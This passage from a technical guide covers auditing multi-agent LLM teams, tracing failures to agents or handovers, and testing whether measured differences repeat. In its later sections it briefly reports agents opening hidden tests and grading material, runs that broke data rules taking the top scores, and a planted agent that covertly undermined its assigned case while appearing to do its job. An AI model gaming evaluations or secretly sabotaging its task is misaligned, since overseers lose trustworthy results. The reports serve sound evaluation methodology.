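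The remaining 16 contracts need different fixes. The six unsettled ones may need only a status update, though an orchestrator might treat the work as unfinished and assign it again. The three with no further entry may point to lost messages. The four missing from the ledger suggest that agents can assign work by a route that the software doesn't log, and the auditor should probably look into that first.

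### How the counts differ between structures

DESBench publishes these counts alongside its main results. The table gives averages for GPT-5.4 on the LangGraph framework over the three scenarios in the larger factory. The last row is the total number of activation records and settlement events divided by the number of completed operations.

| Average per run | Centralised | Hierarchical | Peer-based | Holonic |
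|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation records | 118.0 | 191.7 | 332.1 | 129.8 |
| Settlement events | 157.2 | 152.5 | 226.1 | 91.7 |
| Settled contracts | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| Records per completed operation | 7.0 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 13.3 |

An auditor has to reconcile twice as many records per operation for the peer-based team as for the centralised team. In the hierarchical team, each extra decision by an Area adds an activation record, but each completed operation has about four settlement events, the same as in the centralised team.

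In the larger factory, peer-based teams that finish every job have at least 240 messages, 200 activation records and 160 settlement events. Some teams exceed these minimums, always by seven messages and four activation records for every two settlement events. This ratio holds for all three models.

The fixed ratio is consistent with the earlier explanation that refused contracts produced the extra messages, since each refusal would repeat the same short procedure. If so, GPT-5.4's Cells refused about 33 contracts per run, and each refusal added 13 entries for an auditor to match. DESBench's protocol traces could confirm this, since they are meant to help diagnose rejections.

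The decision sources provide another check. In nearly every set of runs, the model's decisions and the fallback decisions add up exactly to the number of activation records. One exception is GPT-5.4's holonic team in the smaller factory, which averaged 193.0 activation records and 192.3 decisions. All of its runs broke off early, so the software may have activated an agent just before the run stopped. This check is useful for finding broken entries, but it can't establish that the trace is complete, because the same software produces both counts and an event it failed to record would be missing from both.

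The count of open contracts is misleading. A perfect run in the larger factory completes 40 operations but ends with 10 settled contracts and 30 open ones. In the smaller factory, it completes 30 operations and ends with 10 settled and 20 open. The number of settled contracts always matches the number of finished jobs, so the software apparently settles only the last contract for each job and leaves the earlier ones open. The count of completed but unsettled contracts should include those earlier contracts, but it is zero.

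Comparing the raw counts of open contracts would therefore favour the wrong team. In the first scenario, GPT-5.4's centralised team finished all its work but ended with 30 open contracts, while its holonic team ended with 16.9. The holonic team had 19.6 contracts in total (2.7 settled and 16.9 open) and completed 16.0 operations. If each operation has one contract, the work for about 3.6 contracts was unfinished. The peer-based team's refused contracts don't seem to be counted as either settled or open, since those two counts add up to exactly 40.

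Before using a counter like this, it helps to test it on a small job known to have finished correctly. If the counter reports a problem, its definition probably differs from what its name suggests.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Separate articles require both to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

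Article 12 is much less specific than the measures above. It sets no minimum completeness rate, doesn't require hash chains or signatures, and doesn't mention handovers between agents. It lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

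The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates may therefore be out of date, so readers can check the current consolidated text to see whether the duty already applies to a particular system.

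## Tracing a failure to the agent or handover that caused it

An audit trail can show everything the agents did without showing why the run failed. A failed run often contains several mistakes, and some of them may have made no difference to the result. It's best to work in this order:

1. Classify the failure.
2. Find the first decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed.
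3. Check whether that error crossed a handover from one agent to another.
4. Change that step, rerun everything after it, and see whether the team now succeeds.

Suppose the diorite team from the first section tries to craft its wall from five blocks instead of six. The recipe worker reported six blocks, but the orchestrator wrote "five" in its assignment to the crafting worker. The failure is a garbled instruction, and the first decisive error is the orchestrator's assignment. The error crossed a handover because the crafting worker acted on it. To test this explanation, the analyst changes "five" to "six" in the assignment and reruns the crafting step.

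### Classifying the failure

A coding agent can write a good fix and still fail because the test is wrong, so it helps to check the task before blaming an agent. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human annotators sorted coding failures by cause with a kappa of 0.929, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker models blamed the task too often and constructed plausible defences of the agent instead of finding its mistake.

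The usual starting point for failures attributable to the team is MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen failure modes in three categories. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, based on a close reading of 150 traces.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
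| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, checking incorrectly |

Human experts applying MAST reached a kappa of 0.88. A language-model annotator agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement ((0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77)), probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so kappa is more informative than the raw percentage. The labels in Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a public copy of 1,242 annotated traces, come from that annotator, OpenAI's o1. Testing a new judge against them therefore partly measures its agreement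 with o1.

Later work has shown where MAST fits less well. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several failure modes can't occur unless agents communicate. A lone agent can't ignore another agent, for example, so it will look better than a team in that category, whatever its other faults. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents that act for different people and hold private information. It adds some failure modes that MAST lacks and drops three of MAST's (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) because they assume that the agents share one process.

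Choosing a single main cause is harder than marking every failure mode present. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to its four most common patterns so that each could be matched to a repair. Even with four categories, its three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.62 when choosing the main one.

Writing out the name of a failure mode is safer than giving its MAST code. MAST uses code 2.4 for withheld information, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for agents that interpret the same target differently.

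### Finding the first decisive error

Some diagnostic methods list every error in a trace, while others look for the error that started a cascade. *DCFA* (2026) argues for finding the decisive error instead, because correcting it could reverse the failure.

The formal test is to replace one step of the failed run with a correct one and let the run continue. If the team then succeeds, the step was decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one run can pass this test. Choosing the earliest gives a single answer, though not always the most useful one. If a vague report led the orchestrator to write "five", correcting either the report or the assignment would save the wall. The earliest-error rule would select the report, but a designer might prefer to make the orchestrator check numbers before sending them.

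*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes. It attributes much of language models' apparent weakness at identifying causes to benchmarks that accept only one. Even people with the same training don't always agree. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose the same point in the trace 74% of the time, and at least two did 96% of the time.

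Published accuracy figures use two measures, both defined in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Step accuracy is the share of failures for which a method finds the exact step that caused the failure. Agent accuracy is the share for which it finds the right agent, even if it misses the step. If an orchestrator takes 20 of a run's 40 steps, a method that correctly identifies only the orchestrator still leaves 20 steps to search for the error.

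When a team succeeds at a task in some runs and fails in others, comparing the runs can narrow the search for the cause. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, align repeated runs of a centralised team by the information obtained in each, such as a database's structure, regardless of which actions led to it. The developer can then look for the first of these milestones where failed runs differ from successful ones. Yan and colleagues evaluated the tool with a case study and expert interviews, so its accuracy is unknown.

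### Checking the handover

To find out whether an error crossed a handover, an analyst can follow one piece of information from the sender to the receiver.

| What the trace shows | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The sender never had the information | An earlier step |
| The sender had it but omitted or changed it | The sender's message |
| The message included it, but the receiver never opened the message | Delivery, or the way the receiver collects messages |
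| The receiver read it and did something else | The receiver |
| The receiver followed it correctly, but it was wrong | An earlier step, and perhaps a missing check |

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team writing a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could see this request in the team's shared messages but added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers. The reviewer then accepted them. In MAST's terms, the tester ignored another agent's input and the reviewer checked incorrectly. The tester's error came first, but a better second review might also have saved the run.

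Some errors don't cross a handover at all. An agent may receive everything it needs and combine it badly, as many did in SILO-BENCH.

### Changing the step and rerunning

Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so one successful rerun proves little. The analyst should rerun from the same point several times, both with and without the correction. If the corrected version succeeds in nine of ten runs and the uncorrected version in only two, the explanation is good. If the uncorrected version succeeds in eight, the original failure was mostly bad luck.

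Researchers use the same idea to build test sets in which the cause of each failure is known. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects a fault, which produced 12,326 failed runs. *AgenTracer* combines injected faults with replays of corrected steps and uses the results to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On Who&When, an earlier set of naturally occurring failures, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. Injected faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a method trained on them needs to be tested on natural failures.

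### Two measures of error amplification

An analyst may also want to know whether a team structure multiplies errors in general. Kim and colleagues measured this in two ways and got very different answers. The first divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, which gives (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18 for independent teams, whose members never communicate. The second is an estimate from the traces.

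| Architecture | Failure rate | Amplification from final results | Amplification estimated from traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.534 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 0.630 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 0.523 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 0.548 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 0.537 | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the first measure, but only the value for independent teams falls within that range when calculated from these averages. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Centralised teams had an amplification of 0.57 on financial research and 1.66 on Minecraft crafting.

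The 17.2 figure can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent fails 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues define the trace estimate as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, and say they obtained it by analysing the tokens in the traces. They give no equation and no rule for deciding which tokens count. The paper alone doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the figures, though their public code includes analysis scripts and some traces, which may help.

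The definition also fits the results badly. Independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures in teams of them, yet these teams have the highest amplification. The published success rates and token efficiency imply that independent teams used only about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent, so a 17-fold increase would have to apply to a small part of those tokens.

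Errors are easier to interpret when they are broken down by type. Two such types are numerical drift, which means accumulated rounding or conversion errors of more than 5%, and context omission, which means failing to use something already established.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | Not given |
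| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | Not given |
| Coordination failure | None | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

Independent teams stay within the single agent's range on the first three error types, so these results don't show a 17-fold increase. Centralised teams did best on context omission, which suggests that an orchestrator is good at detecting missing context. In a hybrid team, the handovers are worth checking early.

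The trace estimate did not significantly predict success on its own (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate had a p-value of 0.022, but was not significant after correcting for testing 19 terms at once. I would use the first measure to compare teams, and treat 17.2 and 4.4 as unexplained estimates until someone publishes the calculation.

### Asking the agents what went wrong

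The simplest way to automate diagnosis is to give one language model the whole trace and ask it what caused the failure. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asks the agents instead. A separate model first lists every component that could have failed, including people and equipment. Each agent then reviews its own log, writes a report on itself and the other agents, and votes privately. The software adds up the votes. In the full protocol, the agents also read one another's reports and question one another before voting.

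The researchers planted faults in two systems. RehabTeam plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children, using synthetic patients, and has seven possible fault sites. TradingAgents uses twelve agents to analyse investments and has fifteen possible fault sites. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named exactly the right components. The multiples compare each method's token use with that of a single judge on the same model.

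| System and model | Single judge | Separate reports and votes | Full protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% (4.7×) | 42.0% (9.4×) |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% (6.8×) | 29.3% (10.6×) |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% (5.7×) | 18.7% (10.5×) |
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% (14×) | 66.7% (82×) |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% (23×) | 48.0% (111×) |
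| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% (19×) | 50.0% (78×) |

The short version, with separate reports and votes, cost 5 to 23 times as much as the single judge. The full protocol cost roughly 80 to 110 times as much on TradingAgents and was less accurate than the short version in all six rows.

Discussion lowered accuracy because the agents copied one another's suspicions. TradingAgents had a strange but harmless fault in its data feed, which reported financial results from the future, and many agents mentioned it. When they voted separately, they usually named the component that had caused the failure. After reading the other reports, many kept that name on their ballots but added the Fundamentals Analyst, which used the feed. The added votes changed the result, and accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the three models. Having the agents question one another recovered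 only part of the loss.

POIROT's lead over the single judge is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers supply the number of components that failed, and POIROT's last step names exactly that many. In a real investigation, nobody would know this number in advance. The single judge's list is scored without adjustment, so one extra name makes it wrong.

The token budgets were also unequal, though they were close in one comparison. With DeepSeek on RehabTeam, agents that voted straight from their logs, without writing reports, used slightly fewer tokens than the single judge (24,100 against 26,700) and were right more often (32% against 17.3%). So the higher accuracy doesn't come entirely from using more tokens.

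On 121 cases from Who&When, the short version named the right agent 48% to 55% of the time, and the single judge did so 31% to 41% of the time. Most of these teams have three agents, and picking one at random would be right about 36% of the time, so the single judge did little better than guessing.

Both methods almost always failed on one kind of fault. The Bull Researcher in TradingAgents is supposed to argue for an investment, but the planted fault made it undermine the case while appearing to do its job. The full protocol identified it in 3 of 51 runs.

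### Telling the judge how the team is organised

MAScope, the system in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, keeps the single judge but gives it more context. A first model uses a trace to work out which agents communicate with each other. A second model then diagnoses the failure, using the trace, the team's structure, how often each MAST failure mode occurs in teams of that kind, and a short description of those teams' typical problems.

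The likely fault site differs between layered teams, in which work passes forward through a series of stages, and centralised ones.

| | Layered | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that are unusually common | Withheld information, ignored input | Stopping too early, incomplete or incorrect checking |
| Where to look first | Each handover, in order | The central agent's checks as it combines results |
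| If the result lacks a requirement | Find the first stage whose output leaves it out | See whether the central agent compared the result with the original request |

These are places to start reading, but the evidence for them is weak. In the main set of 851 traces, all the layered teams come from one framework (ChatDev) and all the centralised ones from another (Magentic), so the difference in failures could come from the frameworks' prompts or tasks rather than the team structure. The advice for peer-based teams is weaker still, because the paper treats code 2.1 as a role violation, whereas MAST uses it for a restarted conversation.

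Liu and colleagues score diagnosis with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is higher when a judge finds real faults without raising false alarms, and rare failure modes count as much as common ones. Knowing the true structure raised the score of a small model, gpt-mini, from 0.173 to 0.350, but raised that of the stronger gpt-5.4 only from 0.372 to 0.399. With a structure that a model had inferred, gpt-mini still scored 0.346. The inferred structure was right for 94% of the 851 traces, but for only 76.5% of a set in which every team used the same framework.

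Much of gpt-mini's improvement may come from learning how often each failure occurs in a particular framework. On traces with injected faults from other frameworks, its score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. Giving the judge the overall failure rates without the team's structure would be a useful control. Even the best score, 0.399, is too low to justify accepting a diagnosis without reading the trace.

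### Simple warning counters

Counters take much less compute than a judge and can run on every trace. Wang and colleagues built two of the three counters below into their simulated factory, and most message logs contain the data for the third.

| Counter | What a high count can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points with no legal action | Earlier choices or a shortage of capacity left an agent stuck | Which choice caused it, since the stuck agent may have done nothing wrong |
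| Repeated requests | A lost message, an ignored request or a loop | Which of these happened, or whether the repeat was a sensible second attempt |
| Fallback decisions | The model returned actions that the rules didn't allow | Legal actions that were bad choices |

A low count on the third counter, fallback decisions, can be misleading. In the larger factory, GPT-5.4's holonic teams had almost no fallbacks, but nearly all their runs stopped early. The peer-based teams had the most fallbacks and finished every job. Fallbacks were still only about one in every 180 of their decisions, so a rate is more informative than a total.

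*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that repeated steps account for 15.7% of MAST failures, so repeated requests deserve particular attention. The counter should separate automatic resends from requests that an agent wrote again. An agent that asks for the same file three times may be stuck, or it may be checking whether a slow agent has finished.

A run can go badly even when every counter is at zero. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that runs with wrong answers often finish without any hard error signal, and that language-model judges disagree about the causes. Counters are best for choosing which runs to read first, along with a random sample of the runs that triggered none. The analyst can add a count of open contracts after checking what it measures.

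### Adding diagnosis to the overhead

A team that is hard to debug has more overhead than its token use on tasks suggests. Suppose a single agent uses 100,000 tokens per task and a team uses 300,000, an overhead of 200%. Both fail one task in five. Diagnosing a failure takes 50,000 tokens for the single agent, which has one log, and 500,000 for the team. If every failure is diagnosed, the average per task rises to 110,000 tokens for the single agent and 400,000 for the team, an overhead of about 264%.

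| Average tokens per task | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Running the task | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Diagnosis (one-fifth of the cost per failure) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 110,000 | 400,000 |

The overhead is now (400,000 − 110,000) / 110,000 = 264%. The comparison should include the single agent's diagnosis too, since its failures also need explaining. It's best to publish the overhead both with and without diagnosis, because diagnosis is optional and often stops once a system is working well.

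The invented figure of 500,000 tokens is realistic for a large team. On TradingAgents, POIROT's short version used between 492,000 and 583,000 tokens per case. With DeepSeek, it used about 683,000 tokens per correct diagnosis, compared with 75,000 for the single judge and 5 million for the full protocol. The reports were also an inefficient use of tokens with DeepSeek, because voting directly from the logs was already 83% accurate and used less than half as many.

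MAScope's small model would cost about 6% as much as gpt-5.4 over 1,000 traces if the team's structure stays the same and the system infers it only once. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps of a trace without generating text, which cut inference time by 79% compared with the fastest method that uses a language model.

Testing the explanation can use more tokens than finding it. Ten reruns from the midpoint of the team's run in the example would use another 1.5 million tokens, and ten uncorrected reruns for comparison would double that. Most analysts will want to save this test for failures that are expensive or recur.

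## Testing whether a measured difference would repeat

Comparisons between teams need reruns, as diagnoses do. If a centralised team solves 60 of 100 tasks and a peer-based team solves 52, one run of each can't show whether the difference came from the teams' structure or from luck.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones. Setting its temperature to zero makes it pick the most likely token every time, but runs still vary because servers handle requests in changing batches and tiny rounding differences can change which token is most likely. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) also lists load balancing between servers as a cause.

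Small differences then grow, since every token influences the ones after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of one agent, at temperature zero, on a change to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the agent then wrote that it would search for a piece of code, went straight to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source, searched a whole directory and solved the task. In a team, each agent can diverge like this and pass the difference on to others, and the order in which messages arrive probably adds more variation.

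Repeated runs of the same task vary more in what agents pass to their tools, such as search queries, than in the sequence of tools they use. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers ten runs of each of 19 tasks, reports consistency scores of 0.69 for what agents passed to the tools and 0.87 for the sequence.

Variation between identical runs can be large enough to change a ranking. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times on the same 500 coding tasks, and the gap between a set-up's highest and lowest success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. When they compared the three-run averages of two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.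 If the pairings had been team structures, a designer who ran each one three times would often have chosen the wrong one.

### Two coordination designs against none

In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) set out to compare two ways for agents to share information about their failures. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated shop customer and software checks the resulting database. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer at temperature zero.

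Each of 100 tasks had two attempts, one after the other. If the first failed, the software saved its last three tool calls in a shared store. The second attempt then ran under one of three conditions:

- no coordination: the agent never saw the store
- summary: the agent began with a summary of the saved failures
- warning: the agent received a warning whenever it repeated a saved call

Second attempts succeeded 54% of the time in each of the three conditions. But coordination could help only when there was an earlier failure to share information about, so the main test covered tasks where the first attempt had failed under both conditions being compared.

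| Comparison | Tasks | Only the first condition succeeded | Only the second succeeded | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary against warning | 29 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Summary against no coordination | 28 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Warning against no coordination | 35 | 6 | 11 | 18 |

Only tasks with different results under the two conditions can show which is better. The three comparisons had 10, 8 and 17 such tasks, and none showed a detectable effect. With eight tasks, all eight would have had to favour the same condition to reach the usual 5% significance level, and with 17, at least 13 would have had to. Both designs did slightly worse than no coordination, but the test was too small to show whether they hurt or made no difference.

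The store was still empty on the first attempts, so neither design could affect the results, yet the conditions had different success rates. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore repeated the whole experiment on the same tasks.

| Gap on first attempts, in percentage points | First experiment | Repeat | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination minus warning | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Summary minus no coordination | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
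| Summary minus warning | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

The top row is the cleanest comparison because its two conditions sent equivalent requests, according to an inspection of the code. In a separate check on ten tasks, the first requests were identical byte for byte. The combined gap of 5 points has a 95% interval from −2 to +12, so it could easily be due to chance. The 18-point gap in the first experiment looked significant even after correction for testing three pairs (p = 0.012), but it changed sign in the repeat.

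Averaging the two attempts would have hidden this. In the first experiment, the averages were 58% for the summary design, 54% for no coordination and 49% for warnings. Someone who saw only these averages might recommend summaries and advise against warnings, even though the entire difference came from attempts in which neither design was active.

### Which published gains the noise would cover

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy treat the upper ends of their combined intervals as a noise floor, which is 12 points for the cleanest comparison and about 15 for the widest. They compare ten published gains with it. Seven are below 12 points: CA-MCP (1.2), Terrarium (1.0 to 2.7), AgentVerse (1.8), AutoGen (about 6), SILO-BENCH (6), MetaGPT (under 10) and Reflexion on a coding test (11). A gain of 13.5 reported by Ou and colleagues is between the two limits. Their other gain, 17.5, and Reflexion's 22 on a different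 benchmark are above both.

This doesn't show that the seven gains are spurious, because they come from other models and tasks, and some aren't success rates. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy list the gains only to motivate such checks. They found different gaps when they tried another model and another domain, though with only 30 tasks each.

Calling the 12 points a "floor" is also slightly misleading, because they mostly reflect how few tasks there were. Two conditions that send equivalent requests should have a true gap of about zero. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve the width of the interval, so a 6-point gain that is undetectable in an experiment of this size might be quite clear in a much larger one. The two equivalent conditions gave different results on 29% of task pairs. That rate should not shrink as tasks are added, so it can be used to plan the next experiment.

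### One team, two growth rates

Message counts can be even less stable than success rates. For *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste collected all their flat-team runs twice, with identical prompts and the same model version. Each task had 27 matched configurations, with ten runs per configuration in each collection.

| | Chained task | Distributed task |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for growth in messages with team size | 1.92 and 1.93 | 1.76 and 2.44 |
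| Implied growth from two agents to eight | 14-fold and 15-fold | 11-fold and 29-fold |
| Matched configurations that differed after correction | 0 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Results on the chained task were almost identical in the two collections. On the distributed task, the 95% intervals for the two collections' exponents, 1.57 to 1.96 and 2.32 to 2.57, don't overlap. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other. The nearly twelvefold growth in messages described earlier matches the lower exponent, so a much larger figure could as easily have come from the same study.

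Destefanis and Aste attribute the contrast to the team's freedom to decide who talks to whom, which a scattered specification allows and a chain largely removes. This explanation is plausible, but with only two tasks it is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't identify what changed between the collections. Elapsed time is an unlikely cause, because the matched chained runs were further apart in time and still agreed.

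The result of a single run for a team like this is one draw from a wide distribution. Ten runs from one session are better, but their results can be close together and still far from the next session's average. An interval calculated from those ten runs covers only the variation within that session.

A statistically significant difference can also fail to repeat. When shared files were forbidden and two agents held contradictory rules, flat teams of eight succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and teams with a named coordinator in 6 of 10. The difference remained significant after correction. In a later repeat, flat teams succeeded in 20 of 30 runs and teams with a coordinator in 21 of 32. The repeat also blocked access to the grading material, so either luck or that access could explain the original difference.

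### A procedure for repeating the comparison

1. Run one condition against itself. Label two batches of the same team A and B, then analyse them as if they were different teams. Repeated large gaps point to a fault in the set-up. The check needs enough tasks, though. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tried it on 30 and found gaps of 0 to 3.3 points, which they take as a limit on the model's own randomness. If results disagreed as often as in their main experiment, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way.
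2. Pair the runs by task and seed. Hard tasks are hard for both teams, so comparing results task by task removes much of the irrelevant variation, as Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also advises. A seed can fix things like the input data or the order of events. It often can't fix the model's replies, since some providers don't offer that option. Alternating between the teams helps to ensure that a slow or altered server affects both.
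3. Choose the number of tasks from the spread in a pilot, and from the smallest difference that would change a decision. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that planning around the largest gap in existing data makes the required number look too small.
4. Report the average difference with its interval, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task. The individual results should be available as well, because an average can conceal a few enormous runs.
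5. Repeat the experiment in a second session, ideally on another day, and publish both results. If they disagree, the range between them is more honest than a narrow interval around their average.

### How many tasks to run

For paired tasks, *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of tasks:

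n = 7.84 × s² / d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference that matters, and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two teams on the same task. For unpaired runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use about 16 instead of 7.84. In that case, *s* is the standard deviation across runs of one team, and the result is the number of runs for each team.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a hierarchical team uses more tokens than a centralised one, and would switch teams over a difference of 20,000 tokens per task. In a pilot, the per-task differences had a standard deviation, *s*, of 60,000 tokens. The developer also wants to compare success rates. On 30% of the pilot tasks, one team succeeded and the other failed, so *s*² for success is roughly 0.3.

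| Smallest difference that matters | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 7.84 × 60,000² / 20,000² | 71 |
| 10 percentage points of success | 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.10² | 236 |
| 5 percentage points of success | 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.05² | 941 |

In this example, the developer could measure the extra cost with less than a third of the tasks needed to find out whether it brings a 10-point gain.

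The figures of 71 and 236 tasks are for a single comparison. Four structures form six pairs, and a simple correction for testing all six raises the figures to 109 and 364. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared five coordination designs on 100 forecasting questions, and none of the differences between pairs remained statistically significant after such a correction.

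Repeating runs is a poor substitute for adding new tasks. Suppose the standard deviation of 60,000 combines lasting differences between tasks, with a standard deviation of 40,000, and variation between runs, with a standard deviation of about 45,000 (the variances add, not the standard deviations). Running each task three times would then reduce the number of tasks needed from 71 to 45, but each team would have to complete 135 runs instead of 71. Repeating runs makes sense only if new tasks are scarce or expensive to write.

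Real experiments show the same limit. *OpenGameEval* (2026) gave each model 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks, but the smallest difference it could detect between a typical pair of models was about 9.2 points. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 independent lineages of agent software. The smallest change it could detect was about 6.4 to 6.7 points, and unlimited repeats would have lowered that only to 5.9. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost. A study with 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 in total and, by the formula above, could detect a change of about 3 points.

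Counting repeats as if they were separate tasks makes intervals too narrow. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) was originally planned on that basis, with 13 repeats of each of 36 tasks. The repeats turned out to be so similar that 13 were equivalent to between one and about five independent observations, depending on the model and the measure, so the study switched to the task as its unit of analysis.

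If the developer runs the 71 tasks and finds an average difference of 24,000 tokens, with the same spread as in the pilot, the 95% interval is roughly 10,000 to 38,000. The hierarchical team almost certainly uses more tokens in that session, but the developer still can't be sure the difference exceeds the 20,000 that would justify switching.

### Checks that repetition can't replace

A measured difference can repeat even when the comparison is unfair. If one team has three times the token budget, more runs will only measure its advantage more precisely. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends declaring which resources the comparison will match before anyone sees the results. In the audit described earlier, 53 apparent team wins disappeared against a baseline that answered repeatedly. By a rough estimate, 38 of them had been within the noise from the start, while the other 15 were large enough to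 look convincing.

A team's token use per success should include the tokens used in failed runs. Suppose a team succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, using 200,000 tokens in each success and 500,000 in each failure. Including the failures raises its average from 200,000 to 325,000 tokens per success. Faults in the test software should be labeled separately because they don't reflect either team's performance. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote their own test software after finding in a pilot that the standard software had silently corrupted at least 30% of attempts.

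Runs that break the rules should also be counted separately, because they can dominate the top scores. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, only 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, but those 10 included the seven highest scores. Destefanis and Aste found that agents had opened the hidden tests in 234 of their main runs. They still found a saving from shared files after excluding every run with this kind of access.

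A result also needs to be tested on more than one type of task. Mandatory files reduced token use on the distributed task but increased it on the chained one, so either finding alone would have suggested a bad general rule. Results can change even on a new sample of the same task. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested their agents' flight-delay programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained.

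Finally, researchers need to choose the measure before they see the results. A coordination study can compare messages, tokens, turns, delay or success, and can exclude data in several ways, so one of the possible comparisons will often show a difference by chance. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested this with simulated experiments that had no true effect. Language-model analysts that could try one analysis after another on the same data found a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%.

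Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change their plans, and readers can allow for a change if the researchers disclose it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka label each result as planned, exploratory or added later. Destefanis and Aste had committed to running extra trials for any configuration whose results were too imprecise. They reported that 93 configurations met this criterion and that they ran no extra trials for any of them, and they gave their reasons.
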